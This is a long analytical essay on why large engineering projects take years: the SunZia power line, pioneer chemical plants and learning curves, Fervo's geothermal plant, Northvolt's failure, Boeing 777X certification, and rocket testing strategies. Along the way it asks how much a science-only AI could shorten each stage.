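| January 2015 – December 2020 | 6 | The company signed a federal right-of-way agreement in 2016, but New Mexico's regulator dismissed its application; it then worked out a new route |
| December 2020 – June 2023 | 2.5 | Second federal review, for the new route |
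| June 2023 – June 2026 | 3 | Construction from September 2023, first power through the line in 2025, then testing and completion of the wind farm |

The military accepted the line's route, with conditions, in 2011, but objected in 2012 because the line might interfere with missile tests. A senator requested a study in September 2013, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory finished it in March 2014. Two months later the agencies agreed to bury five miles of the line. A capable AI could perhaps have done the analysis in a day, but the dispute was already more than a year old when the senator requested it. The company later moved the route away from the disputed area anyway.

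New Mexico's regulator dismissed the application because it didn't show precisely enough where the line would go. Better engineering documents might have prevented the dismissal. The company also studied sandhill cranes and moved the line to reduce the danger to them, and technical help could have saved time there too. But the company still had to find a route that the military, conservation groups and several governments would accept.

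The company also changed the electrical design from alternating to direct current. From September 2022 to May 2023, engineers reviewed the effect on the western grid. The second federal review ran at the same time and finished slightly later, so a faster engineering study would not have let construction start sooner.

Lawsuits affected the schedule less than one might expect. In 2024, the Tohono O'odham Nation, the Center for Biological Diversity and others sued over the federal approval. A district court dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived it in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal* (2025). By then, crews had finished the section through Arizona's San Pedro Valley, a company spokesman told The Copper Courier (2025).

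The $11 billion project, including a 3,650-megawatt wind farm, was fully operational in June 2026, according to *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (Groom, 2026). Heinrich told Groom it should be possible to reach the right answer in "five, six years, not 17".

### Years and shares by stage

The table uses the 5.5 years from application to operation that Interconnection.fyi measured for plants completed in 2025. It assumes that finding land, signing leases and planning the layout take another year before the application, and that construction and testing take one year. The ranges are wide because the data don't show clearly how the remaining time divides between the periods before and after the connection agreement is signed. Recent waits for an agreement suggest about 3.5 years before signing, but plants completed in 2024 spent 35 months after signing,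 which would leave only 2.6 of the 5.5 years before it.

| Stage | Solar farm, years | Share | SunZia, years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and site control | 1 | 15% | Alongside approval | – |
| Approval: grid studies and agreement for the farm, permits and route changes for SunZia | 2.6–3.5 | 40–54% | 14 | 82% |
| Remaining permits, power contract, finance and equipment | 1–1.9 | 15–29% | Alongside approval | – |
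| Construction and testing | 1 | 15% | 3 | 18% |
| Total | 6.5 | 100% | 17 | 100% |

Uptake adds almost nothing for an individual farm, because its customers are already on the grid and don't have to change anything. Instant design would save less than a year, since landowners would still have to agree to the leases. If other regions matched Texas's speed, they would cut the time before the grid connection agreement by about a third, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 years, without any new technology.

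## First-of-a-kind plants and learning curves

A *first-of-a-kind plant* is the first full-size commercial facility to use a new process, such as a chemical method for recycling plastic. A company with a new process has to build this plant itself, whereas a developer who needs solar panels can order them from companies that already have factories. First-of-a-kind plants often cost much more and produce much less than their designers expect, even when the process works well in the laboratory.

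### Why a larger reactor behaves differently

Suppose a reaction works in a cylindrical vessel 10 centimetres across, and a company wants to run it in a vessel 2 metres across with the same proportions. The reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but the heat escapes through the wall. The larger vessel has 20³ = 8,000 times the volume but only 20² = 400 times the wall area, so each litre has a twentieth of the cooling surface. A reaction that stayed at a steady temperature in the small vessel may overheat in the large one, which speeds it up and releases more heat. Engineers can add cooling coils or feed in the ingredients more slowly, but coils obstruct the stirring and slow feeding reduces output.

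Mixing gets harder too. In a turbulent tank, the mixing time depends mainly on the stirrer's speed, N, and the power needed per litre is proportional to N³D², where D is the tank's diameter. Keeping the same speed in the larger tank would take 400 times as much power per litre. If engineers keep the power per litre the same instead, the stirrer turns 20^(2/3) = 7.4 times more slowly and mixing takes about 7.4 times as long. Ingredients may then react near the inlet before they have spread out, forming unwanted by-products.

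Engineers can calculate these effects in advance, but impurities are harder to plan for because engineers may not know they are there. Many plants recycle their solvent. If 98% of the solvent returns to the reactor after each pass and nothing else removes an impurity, the impurity eventually builds up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 times the amount one pass adds. After ten passes it has reached only nine times that amount, so a short experiment can miss a substance that later ruins the catalyst or corrodes the pipes.

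Laboratory ingredients may also be too clean. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) describes a plastic recycling company that had tested its process on simulated waste. Partway through the commercial project, it discovered that real waste plastic contains cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process couldn't handle one of the contaminants, so the company had to stop and build a pilot plant.

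Solids cause the most trouble. A powder in a silo can hold together like a solid, then take in air and pour out like a liquid. Its behaviour also depends on how earlier equipment crushed, dried or stored it. Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, explains that engineers have few general equations for particles and often rely on trial and error. A review Bell cites found no simple rule for how much stirring power a larger tank of particles needs. Problems can go unnoticed at the bench, because a chemist with filter paper and a scoop gets unrealistically good results.

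### From the bench to a full-size plant

Companies try to find these problems by scaling up in steps. The outputs below are for a hypothetical liquid process. The times for research and the commercial plant are averages from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), and the pilot plant's time comes from Merrow's later paper.

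| Step | Purpose | Output per day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Show that the chemistry works | 1 kilogram | 2.1 years of research |
| Pilot plant | Run the whole process, including recycling, at small scale | 1 tonne | 2.4 years from early planning to start-up, then the experiments |
| Demonstration plant | Test equipment of commercial size | 50 tonnes | Perhaps as long as a commercial plant |
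| Commercial plant | Make a profit | 500 tonnes | Up to 5.4 years: 14 months of project definition, 20 of engineering, 24 of construction and 7 of start-up |

Without a demonstration plant, these steps add up to about ten years plus the time spent running the pilot. The real total may be shorter, because construction usually begins before the engineers finish the design. Individual projects also vary widely, with research taking anywhere from no time to 14 years.

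How far a process can safely be scaled up in one step depends on the material it handles. Merrow knows of one process that went successfully from the bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, but it had only two new steps and handled only liquids and gases. For solids, even the pilot plant may have to be at least a tenth of commercial size to give accurate data.

Some companies try to save money by building a process development unit, which tests only the new steps, instead of a pilot plant, which includes every step. In Merrow's data on chemical projects, the median unit cost $8 million and the median pilot plant $15 million. Units took about 28 months to start producing data and pilots about 29, but 60% of the units failed to provide the essential information, compared with 30% of the pilots. A company that starts with a unit and builds a pilot if the unit fails will spend an average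 of 28 + 0.6 × 29 = 45 months on the two, compared with 29 months if it goes straight to a pilot.

More design work can't always make up for missing pilot data. Merrow describes a project to make aviation fuel from biological feedstocks that skipped the pilot to save time. The engineers knew that impurities could deactivate a catalyst but couldn't list them all, so they added more catalyst. They added a second reactor because the bench reactor had fouled. Well into detailed engineering, they found they still couldn't calculate the flows of heat and material through the plant, and the company paused the project indefinitely.

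### What went wrong at 44 pioneer plants

The 1981 study by Merrow and colleagues, for the research organisation RAND, is still the best-known attempt to measure these problems. Thirty-four companies supplied data on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some new technology. The data included 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants and output figures for 43.

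After adjusting for inflation and other outside events, cost estimates made during research averaged 49% of the final cost, and those made near the end of engineering averaged 93%. Outside causes explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though companies often blamed inflation, regulation or bad weather. Most of the rest came from unproven technology and from making estimates before anyone had studied the site or designed much of the plant.

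Merrow and colleagues combined these factors in a formula. One example is a plant with six process steps and moderate trouble with impurities, where half the investment goes into unproven technology. If the company makes its estimate while the process is still in research and has done almost no work on the site, the formula predicts that the estimate will cover about 43% of the final cost. A plant estimated at $100 million would then cost about $230 million.

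A second formula predicts output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of what the designers intended. It starts at 86% and makes these adjustments:

| Feature of the plant | Change in output, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each process step that is new to commercial use | −9.7 |
| Each 10% of the heat and material calculations based on data from earlier plants | +3.3 |
| Each point of difficulty with waste handling during development, on a scale from 0 to 5 | −4.1 |
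| Mainly processes solids | −17.9 |

Suppose the plastic recycling plant has three new steps, can take 30% of its calculations from earlier plants and scores 2 for waste handling. Its predicted output is 86 − 29 + 10 − 8 − 18, or about 40%. The average for all 43 plants was 72%, but the 15 that processed solids averaged only 49%.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in output, but that figure almost certainly overstates how good the formula is. The researchers had over 400 pieces of information on each plant and chose the four that best fitted 43 plants, so some of the fit is probably luck. Company engineers also rated the difficulties of development after they knew how the plant had turned out.

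Later data support the general pattern but change the numbers. Merrow now runs a consultancy with records of nearly 1,300 innovative projects. In these, each new step reduces output by only 2.6 percentage points for liquids and gases, but by nearly 8 for uniform solids. Plants that process mixed solids, such as ore or household waste, and have three new steps produce less than half of what their owners planned, and take over a year on average to reach steady operation. In the 1981 data, connecting proven steps in a new way had no clear effect on output, but in the larger dataset each new connection reduces it by 4.7 points. The consultancy sells advice on avoiding such problems, and outsiders can't check its data.

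Bell summarizes a 2000 follow-up by Merrow that covered 508 plants, though a fully independent test would be better. Plants using raw solids reached 77% of design capacity, compared with under 40% in an earlier RAND study. Bell suspects that the newer plants used less new technology, so the improvement may be weak evidence of progress in handling solids.

New technology had no clear effect on how long projects took to build, which Merrow attributes to the priority and resources that innovative projects receive. The delay comes after the plant opens. Bell explains that operators have to start a solids plant one step at a time because, for example, they can't adjust a filter until the crystalliser before it produces the right crystals. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), which studied continuous steel casting, found that plants with new processes could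 easily take six years to go from the first good product to regular production at full capacity.

Better forecasts would help only if managers acted on them. In several of the RAND cases, managers sent estimates back as too high, and the reduced estimates were even further from the final cost. Merrow finds that each new step now adds about 3.1% to cost overruns, while companies raise their reserves by only 0.3%. Merrow attributes this gap to company politics, since the project teams understand the risk.

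### The learning curve

Later plants usually do better. A *learning curve* describes how the cost of a unit falls as producers make more of them. The *learning rate*, L, is the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, which means everything made so far. After n doublings,

Cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 20%, a battery that costs $100 when producers have made a million costs $80 at two million, $64 at four million and $51 at eight million. Halving the cost takes ln 0.5/ln 0.8 = 3.1 doublings, or 2^3.1 = 8.6 times the starting cumulative output.

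How many years that takes depends on how quickly output can grow. The table compares a factory product whose cumulative output grows by 30% a year with a plant that takes five years to build. The plant figures are based on a hypothetical company that opens one plant, learns from it, then builds one more, then two, then four, doubling its total every five years.

| | 20% learning rate | 30% learning rate |
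|---|---|---|
| Output needed to halve the cost | 8.6 times the starting total | 3.8 times |
| Factory product | 8.2 years | 5.1 years |
| Plant that takes five years to build | 20 years after the first opens | 10 years |

An AI that helped engineers learn more from each plant could therefore save more time than one that only designed the first plant faster. Raising the learning rate from 20% to 30% would save ten years in this example.

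The company could also build eight plants at once as soon as the first opened, and have nine plants in five years. But all eight could draw only on lessons from the first. Merrow and colleagues warned that companies lose much of the chance to learn if they design the next plants before the first one is running.

A smooth curve can also understate how much the second plant improves. In the RAND formula, an exact copy of the recycling plant has no new steps, and its designers can take all their calculations from the first plant. Its predicted output is about 93%, up from 40%. If it costs the same to build, the capital cost per tonne falls by 56% in a single doubling. Merrow and colleagues didn't expect such gains to last long, and thought they might stop after the second or third plant.

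### Does making more cause the cost to fall?

Learning curves fit many products well, but a good fit doesn't prove that production causes the savings. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can cause output to rise. Larger factories and cheaper materials can also cut costs without any learning.

Steady progress outside the factory can produce a convincing learning curve. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 7% a year because university researchers keep finding better materials, while its cumulative output happens to grow by 25% a year. Output doubles every 3.1 years, and the cost falls by 20% in that time. An analyst would calculate a learning rate of 20%, even though the manufacturers had learned nothing from making the product.

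The Second World War offers a better test, because the military decided how many aircraft and ships it needed largely without regard to price. Using data on American wartime production, the economists François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If that split holds for other products, a science-only AI might speed up the trend without waiting for more factories. Some of the gains from experience may also be technical, such as working out why a machine keeps jamming, but such problems only show up once the machine is running.

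### Fervo's wells and power plant

The American company Fervo Energy builds *enhanced geothermal systems*. It drills into hot rock that contains too little natural water to be useful, turns the wells sideways and cracks the rock between them with high-pressure water. Water pumped down one well heats up as it flows through the cracks to another, and this heat runs a power plant at the surface.

In early 2024 the company reported that it had drilled a well at Cape Station in Utah in 21 days, 70% less time than its first horizontal well had taken in Nevada in 2022. Over the first four horizontal wells in Utah, the cost per well fell from $9.4 million to $4.8 million. If only those four wells are counted, the cost roughly halved while the total number of wells doubled twice, which gives a learning rate of 29%. If the company's two earlier horizontal wells in Nevada are included, the total doubled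 only once, from three to six, and the learning rate is 49%.

Both rates reflect what others had learned as well as Fervo's own learning. Researchers at a government-funded site next to Cape Station had already drilled into similar granite, and the oil industry had spent decades improving horizontal drilling and diamond-tipped bits. This makes it hard to predict how much cheaper the next hundred wells will be.

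The power plant took much longer to build than a well. Nexithon Technologies' *Fervo Energy's Cape Station* (2026) gives the building time as 23 months, but also gives June 2023 as the start of work, which would make it 39 months. The plant connected to the grid on 24 September 2026. According to Fervo Energy, it began commercial operation six days later, a day before the contractual deadline, with a net output of 33 megawatts. That was roughly nine times the output of the Nevada project, which produced about 3.5 megawatts in its 2023 test. Two more units are due by January 2027 and would bring the total to about 100 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026).

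Faster drilling matters most because a project needs many wells. One rig would need almost four years to drill 20 wells at 70 days each, but 14 months at 21 days each. With drilling that fast, the project's length probably depends on how long it takes to build the power plant, get its equipment and raise the money for both. Fervo had its 21-day well by early 2024, but the first electricity came more than two and a half years later. The public record doesn't show how much of that time went on construction and how much on raising money, though the company was still raising money in May 2026, when it sold shares to the public.

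The plant also hasn't run long enough to be compared with the RAND sample. That comparison would use its output from about April to September 2027. It will take years to find out whether the rock cools too quickly. Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* calls the opening a milestone but notes that the industry still has to bring down its high costs.

### Northvolt's battery factory

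Northvolt, a Swedish company that two former Tesla executives founded in 2016, tried to make electric car batteries on a large scale in Europe. It had a pilot line in Västerås before it opened its main factory in Skellefteå.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | The Skellefteå factory made its first battery cell |
| May 2022 | It began deliveries to customers |
| 2023 | It produced less than 1% of its planned 16 gigawatt-hours a year |
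| June 2024 | BMW cancelled an order worth €2 billion |
| November 2024 | Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection in the United States, with about $30 million in available cash and $5.8 billion of debt |
| March 2025 | It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden |

Only three of the 43 RAND plants produced less than a quarter of their intended output in the second half of their first year. Northvolt did far worse in its second year, although the comparison is slightly unfair because it was still adding production lines.

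The first delays were largely technical. Battery makers mix powders into a paste, coat it onto thin metal foil and dry it, so they face many of the usual problems of handling solids. Small faults in the coating can ruin a cell. As with chips, a factory can run all day and still have little to sell if too few cells pass inspection. Asian companies already knew how to make cells at scale. Northvolt bought machines from Chinese and South Korean suppliers but struggled to run them reliably. Merrow finds that technology new only to the company using it still adds 8% to cost overruns.

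Northvolt's organisational choices made its technical problems harder to solve. While its first factory was still missing its targets, the company was trying to make its own cathode material, recycle old batteries and develop factories in Germany and Canada. When co-founder Peter Carlsson stepped down as chief executive in November 2024, he conceded that the company should have slowed its expansion earlier.

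The company ran out of money after BMW cancelled its order because of late deliveries. Demand for electric cars had also grown more slowly than expected, which made investors less willing to fund further losses. A science-only AI might have found the causes of the faulty cells sooner, perhaps soon enough to keep BMW's order. It could also have calculated that the expansion plan was unrealistic, but managers would still have had to cancel the new factories.

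## A new airliner

Boeing launched the 777X in November 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020, but no airline had received one by December 2026. The 777X is a long-range jet developed from the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, so much of the design was familiar. The main new parts are the engines, a carbon-fibre composite wing, and wingtips that fold to fit existing airport gates. The first version, the 777-9, made its first flight in January 2020. Boeing has since spent longer on testing and approval than the roughly six years between launch and first flight.

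### How a design gets its type certificate

A *type certificate* confirms that a design meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it after roughly these steps.

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed rules | The manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules apply | Documents |
| Compliance plan | The manufacturer proposes a calculation, test or inspection for each rule | Documents |
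| Safety analysis | Engineers work out how parts could fail and what would follow | Calculation and documents |
| Ground tests | Engineers bend the structure, run the engines and test the systems | Hardware |
| Company test flights | The manufacturer's pilots look for problems | Flying |
| Type inspection authorization (TIA) | The FAA reviews the evidence and allows official test flights | Documents |
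| Official test flights | Crews show that the aircraft meets the rules | Flying |
| Type certificate | The FAA accepts the final reports | Documents |
| Production approval | Inspectors check that the factory builds what the FAA approved | Inspection |

The standard rules didn't cover folding wingtips, for example, so the FAA wrote special ones. Among other things, the aircraft must have ways to prevent a take-off with the tips in the wrong position.

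Engineers can't settle every safety question with test flights. They usually have to show that a failure severe enough to destroy the aircraft happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through test flights alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. The 777-9 test fleet had flown about 4,800 hours by July 2026.

Engineers therefore calculate the risk. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a software error that stops both, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. Much of the paperwork exists to rule out such shared causes.

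Other tests take years but don't have to delay the first delivery. In a fatigue test, machines load and unload a whole airframe to imitate decades of flights. The FAA can certify an aircraft before this test ends, as long as no aircraft in service has made more than half as many flights as the test has simulated so far.

The FAA split the 777-9's official tests into five phases. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Commercial CEO* (2026), the FAA approved phase 4B, one of the biggest remaining pieces, in early June 2026. Phase 5 covers long flights over oceans and other places far from an airport, where a twin-engine aircraft must be able to continue on one engine.

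Production approval can hold up deliveries even after certification. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can start deliveries from its new assembly line for the 737, its smaller airliner.

### Seven years of slips

The table gives the dates Boeing announced for the first delivery and the main reasons for each change.

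| Announced | First delivery expected | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2020 | Original plan |
| October 2019 | Early 2021 | Engine durability |
| July 2020 | 2022 | Weak demand in the pandemic, new certification requirements |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Flight control changes, stricter oversight, weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | More time needed to meet certification requirements |
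| October 2024 | 2026 | Failure of an engine mounting part, a strike |
| October 2025 | 2027 | Certification work slower than planned |

In whole calendar years, engine trouble accounts for one of the seven, and the mounting part and the strike together account for another. Certification was at least part of the reason for the other five, though Boeing also blamed the pandemic for two of them.

The first problem appeared in the summer of 2019, when GE found that a fixed part in the engine's compressor was wearing out too soon. It stopped production and strengthened the part without changing the engine's aerodynamics, according to GE's *Special Delivery*. That September, Boeing bent a complete airframe to test whether it could carry the required 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The fuselage tore open at about 99% of the target. The failure didn't move the delivery date, because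 Boeing was already waiting for the modified engines.

On 8 December 2020, a test aircraft's nose pitched up and down without any command from the pilots. Boeing developed a software fix and, in the meantime, told its test pilots how to avoid a repeat. The FAA still refused permission for official test flights in May 2021. Its reasons included missing data and an unfinished safety assessment, according to Aerospace Testing International's *FAA warns Boeing of 777X certification challenges*. The FAA also complained that the dates for new software kept slipping. It wrote that certification was "realistically going to be mid to late 2023", according to Skift's *Airlines Will Have to Wait Longer on Next Gen Boeing 777 Jet* (2021), but the official test flights didn't begin until July 2024.

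The FAA had become stricter after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. It had delegated much of that aircraft's certification to Boeing's staff. On the 777X, it wanted to see more of the evidence itself.

A month after the official flights began, Boeing found a broken thrust link during scheduled maintenance after a test flight (Kamel 2024, *Boeing pauses 777X flight tests after engine mounting structure failure*). The link transfers the engine's push to the wing, and an unintended vibration had broken it. Flights resumed in January 2025 with a temporary fix (Flying, *Boeing Clears Hurdle for Long-Delayed 777X*).

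By July 2026 Boeing had finished half of the planned certification testing, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The first half had taken two years, including the five-month pause. At that pace the second half would take until mid-2028, but Boeing hoped to go faster now that the FAA had approved most of the remaining tests.

An engine seal then became the latest threat to the schedule. In September, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that some tests might slip into 2027 because of a pending engine approval (*Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, in German). A day later, GE's finance chief said that the old seal was good enough for the certification work and that a redesigned one was going through separate approval, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. Both companies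 still expected deliveries in 2027. In November, though, certification was heading for another delay, according to the summary of Aviation Week's podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*.

### Three quicker programmes

The original 777 was a completely new design, but it took little more than a third as long as the 777X has taken so far.

| Aircraft | Launch to first flight, years | First flight to certification, years | Certification to passenger service, years | Total, years |
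|---|---|---|---|---|
| 777 (launched 1990) | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 787 (launched 2004) | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 737 MAX 8 (launched 2011) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 777-9 (launched 2013) | 6.2 | 6.9 so far | – | 13.1 so far |

Boeing tested the 777 with nine aircraft, while the 777-9 has had four dedicated test aircraft for most of its programme. Most of the 787's delay came before its first flight. Boeing showed a prototype without its main systems in July 2007 and did not fly a 787 until 29 months later.

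The 777 went 18 years before any passenger died in a crash, so an aircraft certified quickly can be very safe. But the 737 MAX was certified almost as fast, and one crashed 17 months after the model entered service.

### Does certification find faults or just take time?

The strongest evidence of wasted time is how little the 777-9 test aircraft have flown. They took six and a half years to log 4,800 hours, which four aircraft would log in 20 months if each flew 60 hours a month.

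The 737-7, the smallest version of the MAX, is an even clearer case. It first flew in March 2018 and received its certificate in the third quarter of 2026. In those eight years it made 441 test flights totalling 686 hours, less than a month of continuous flying. By July 2026 flight testing was complete, and the remaining work was mainly getting the last documents and technical approvals through the FAA.

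But the tests found real faults that the designers had missed. The compressor part wore out, the fuselage tore, the nose moved on its own and the thrust link broke. On the 737, Boeing discovered rare conditions in which the system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat. The FAA certified the 777X's engine in September 2020, more than five years before GE disclosed the problem with its seal. If Boeing had kept to its original schedule, that problem might have been discovered on aircraft carrying passengers.

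But the faults account for only a small part of the seven years. The compressor problem delayed the first flight by about six months, and the thrust link problem halted flights for about five. The pitch problem certainly added delay too, although the public record doesn't separate the time spent fixing the software from the time spent proving that it worked.

Most of the rest seems to have gone on analysis and documents, which matter for safety. Informa Markets (2021) called technical faults like the 777-9's fairly common in development and found Boeing's failure to follow its own procedures "far more troubling". A good safety analysis should also have caught the fatal weakness of the 737 MAX. Its flight control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

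A science-only AI could trace every effect of a sensor failure, check the software and draft the compliance reports. It might also have predicted the vibration that broke the thrust link. It would be less help with the assumption about pilots, since that depends on what frightened people do when several alarms sound at once. Boeing now tests such assumptions formally with human crews. The FAA would also need to check the AI's analysis, and it would have good reason to check carefully. Regulators already accept some calculations in place of tests, a practice called certification by analysis, but they first want evidence that the calculations match real aircraft. (Digital design didn't keep Boeing's T-7A military trainer on schedule either.)

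Certification includes useful tests and a great deal of waiting, and better technical work could reduce the waiting more easily than the tests. Some waiting will remain, though, if the FAA still has to review everything with the same number of people.

### A ten-year backlog

Boeing says it had unfilled orders for more than 6,300 commercial aircraft at the end of September 2026. Everything-PR's *Boeing Comeback* (2026) reports 475 deliveries in the first nine months of the year, or about 630 a year. At that rate, the orders would take about ten years to fill.

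Boeing has had trouble building airliners faster. It wanted to deliver 500 of its 737s in 2026 but delivered 367 in nine months, and it doesn't expect to sustain production of 47 a month until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) partly attributes the company's third-quarter loss to its suppliers.

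The 777X will start much more slowly. Emirates, its largest customer, expects three to five aircraft near the end of 2027 and perhaps ten the following year, the airline's president said in *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. Customers have ordered more than 620 aircraft in the 777X family, according to Boeing's *Lufthansa's first 777-9 takes flight* (2026). Boeing's deliveries of the older 777 peaked at just under 100 a year, and at that rate these orders would take more than six years to fill.

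Boeing tried to save time by building 777-9s before certification, much as Moderna made its vaccine before it had the trial results. A vaccine that passes its trial is ready to ship, but Boeing has to modify the aircraft it built before tests found faults. Emirates plans to refuse its first ten, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*.

Boeing's backlog of existing orders would delay even a brilliant new design. The company has begun early work on a possible new jet, but its CEO, Kelly Ortberg, said it must first improve its finances, technology and deliveries (Compton (2026), in *New Boeing aircraft development hampered by backlog of existing orders, says CEO*).

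### How fast a fleet changes

Airliners typically stay in service for two to three decades. The first 777 built made its last flight in 2018, 24 years after its first. If aircraft last 25 years and their ages are evenly spread, airlines replace 4% of the fleet a year. A new design that won every order from the first day would make up half the fleet after 12.5 years. If the fleet also grew by 3% a year, the design would reach half in about nine years.

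The benefits build up just as slowly. If the new design burns 20% less fuel, replacing 4% of the fleet in the first year cuts total fuel use by 0.8%, before counting any growth in traffic. High enough fuel prices can lead airlines to retire old aircraft early, but only if the manufacturer can build replacements.

Some improvements can be made to aircraft already in service. Boeing plans to retrofit existing 737 MAX aircraft with the safer anti-ice system and better sensors for the angle of the airflow. Finding such improvements may therefore be a better use of a science-only AI than designing a new airliner, at least for the first decade.

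### Years and shares by stage

The table assumes that Boeing will deliver the first 777-9 at the end of 2027. It counts uptake as 12.5 years, the time a design would need to make up half of a fleet that isn't growing.

| Stage | 777, years | Share including uptake | 777-9, years | Share to delivery | Share including uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, building the first aircraft and ground tests | 3.7 | 22% | 6.2 | 44% | 23% |
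| First flight to official test flights | Part of the row below | – | 4.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Official tests and approval | 1.0, including company flights | 6% | 3.4 | 24% | 13% |
| Scale-up | Alongside uptake | – | Alongside uptake | – | – |
| Uptake | 12.5 | 73% | 12.5 | – | 47% |
| Total | 17.2 | 100% | 26.6 | 100% (14.1 years) | 100% |

The design row starts at launch and leaves out earlier studies, which began in 2011 for the 777X. The row also includes time spent building and testing hardware, so instant design would have saved less than 6.2 years on the 777-9. If the 777-9 had gone from first flight to service as quickly as the original 777, it would have saved 6.9 years.

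## Rockets built by analysis first or by repeated testing

Boeing has to find the faults in a new airliner before it carries passengers, but a company testing a rocket with nobody aboard can accept losing it. Some rocket makers therefore build cheap early versions, fly them, lose several and change the design after each loss. Others analyse the design and test its parts on the ground until they expect the first flight to succeed. NASA developed the Space Launch System (SLS) this way, and it sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

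SpaceX is the best-known company that works by repeated testing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a five-step procedure: question the requirements, delete unnecessary parts, optimise the rest, shorten the cycle, and only then automate. In practice, engineers using either approach calculate and test, but they differ in how many faults they are willing to leave undiscovered until a flight.

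### When it pays to fly early

Suppose a new rocket has eight faults, and each would destroy a flight. A year of analysis finds half of those that remain. Every fault left at launch costs one rocket, after which the engineers fix it and fly the next. With a years of analysis and a gap of g years between flights, the time until a flight succeeds is roughly

a + g × 8 × (1/2)ᵃ

| Years of analysis | Faults left | Years to success if flights are ten weeks apart | Years to success if flights are three years apart |
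|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

If the next rocket is ready in ten weeks, the fastest plan is to launch at once and lose eight rockets, but if it takes three years, it is best to spend four years on analysis first. The cost of failure also matters. Losing eight rockets at $100 million each would cost $800 million, but NASA's inspector general put the cost of building one SLS at $2.2 billion, so losing eight would cost $17.6 billion.

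The example assumes that each flight reveals a fault and that analysis can find every fault, but either assumption can be wrong. Engineers learn nothing about re-entry from a rocket that explodes in its third minute. Some physics is also much easier to calculate than the rest. When NASA deliberately overloaded an SLS hydrogen tank in 2019, the tank buckled within 3% of the predicted load. On the seventh flight of SpaceX's Starship, by contrast, vibration in the propulsion system was several times stronger than in ground tests, according to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. Two more faults that only a flight could reveal would add about five months to the example's plan with short gaps and six years to the one with long gaps.

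### SLS, Falcon 9 and Starship

The landings of SpaceX's Falcon 9 booster, the lower part of the rocket, were very well suited to repeated testing. Each booster had already done its job for a paying customer before it tried to land, and other companies let theirs fall into the sea. A crash therefore cost very little, and SpaceX was already building the next booster for the next customer. From September 2013 the company brought seven boosters down under power and lost them all, some in planned ocean landings. One ran out of the hydraulic fluid that moved its steering fins. Another tipped over because a throttle valve was too slow. The first successful landing came in December 2015, 27 months after the first attempt. By March 2026 SpaceX had reflown one booster 34 times.

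Starship is a harder project. It has a booster with 33 engines and an upper stage, usually called the ship, and SpaceX wants to reuse both. The company had spent more than $15 billion on it by May 2026, including $1.84 billion in 2024 and about $3 billion in 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026)).

| | SLS | Falcon 9 landings | Starship |
|---|---|---|---|
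| Start | Design announced September 2011 | First powered descent September 2013 | Design announced September 2016 |
| Spending | $23.8 billion by 2022, according to the inspector general | At least $1 billion on reuse, according to SpaceX's head, Elon Musk | Over $15 billion by May 2026 |
| Full-scale flights | 2 | 8 descents up to the first landing | 15 |
| Losses | None | 7 boosters | 5 failed flights, plus prototypes |
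| Milestones | Uncrewed Moon flight November 2022, crewed April 2026 | Landing December 2015, first reuse March 2017 | Orbit September 2026, ship caught by its launch tower November 2026 |

SLS took about 11 years to reach orbit after its design was announced, and Starship took 10, but the two programs spent that time differently.

| SLS | Years | Starship | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture of the first core stage | 8.3 | Design and engine development | 2.8 |
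| Ground tests of that stage | 1.2 | Short flights of ship prototypes | 1.8 |
| Assembly, fuelling tests and launch attempts | 1.7 | Booster, launch pad and environmental review | 2.0 |
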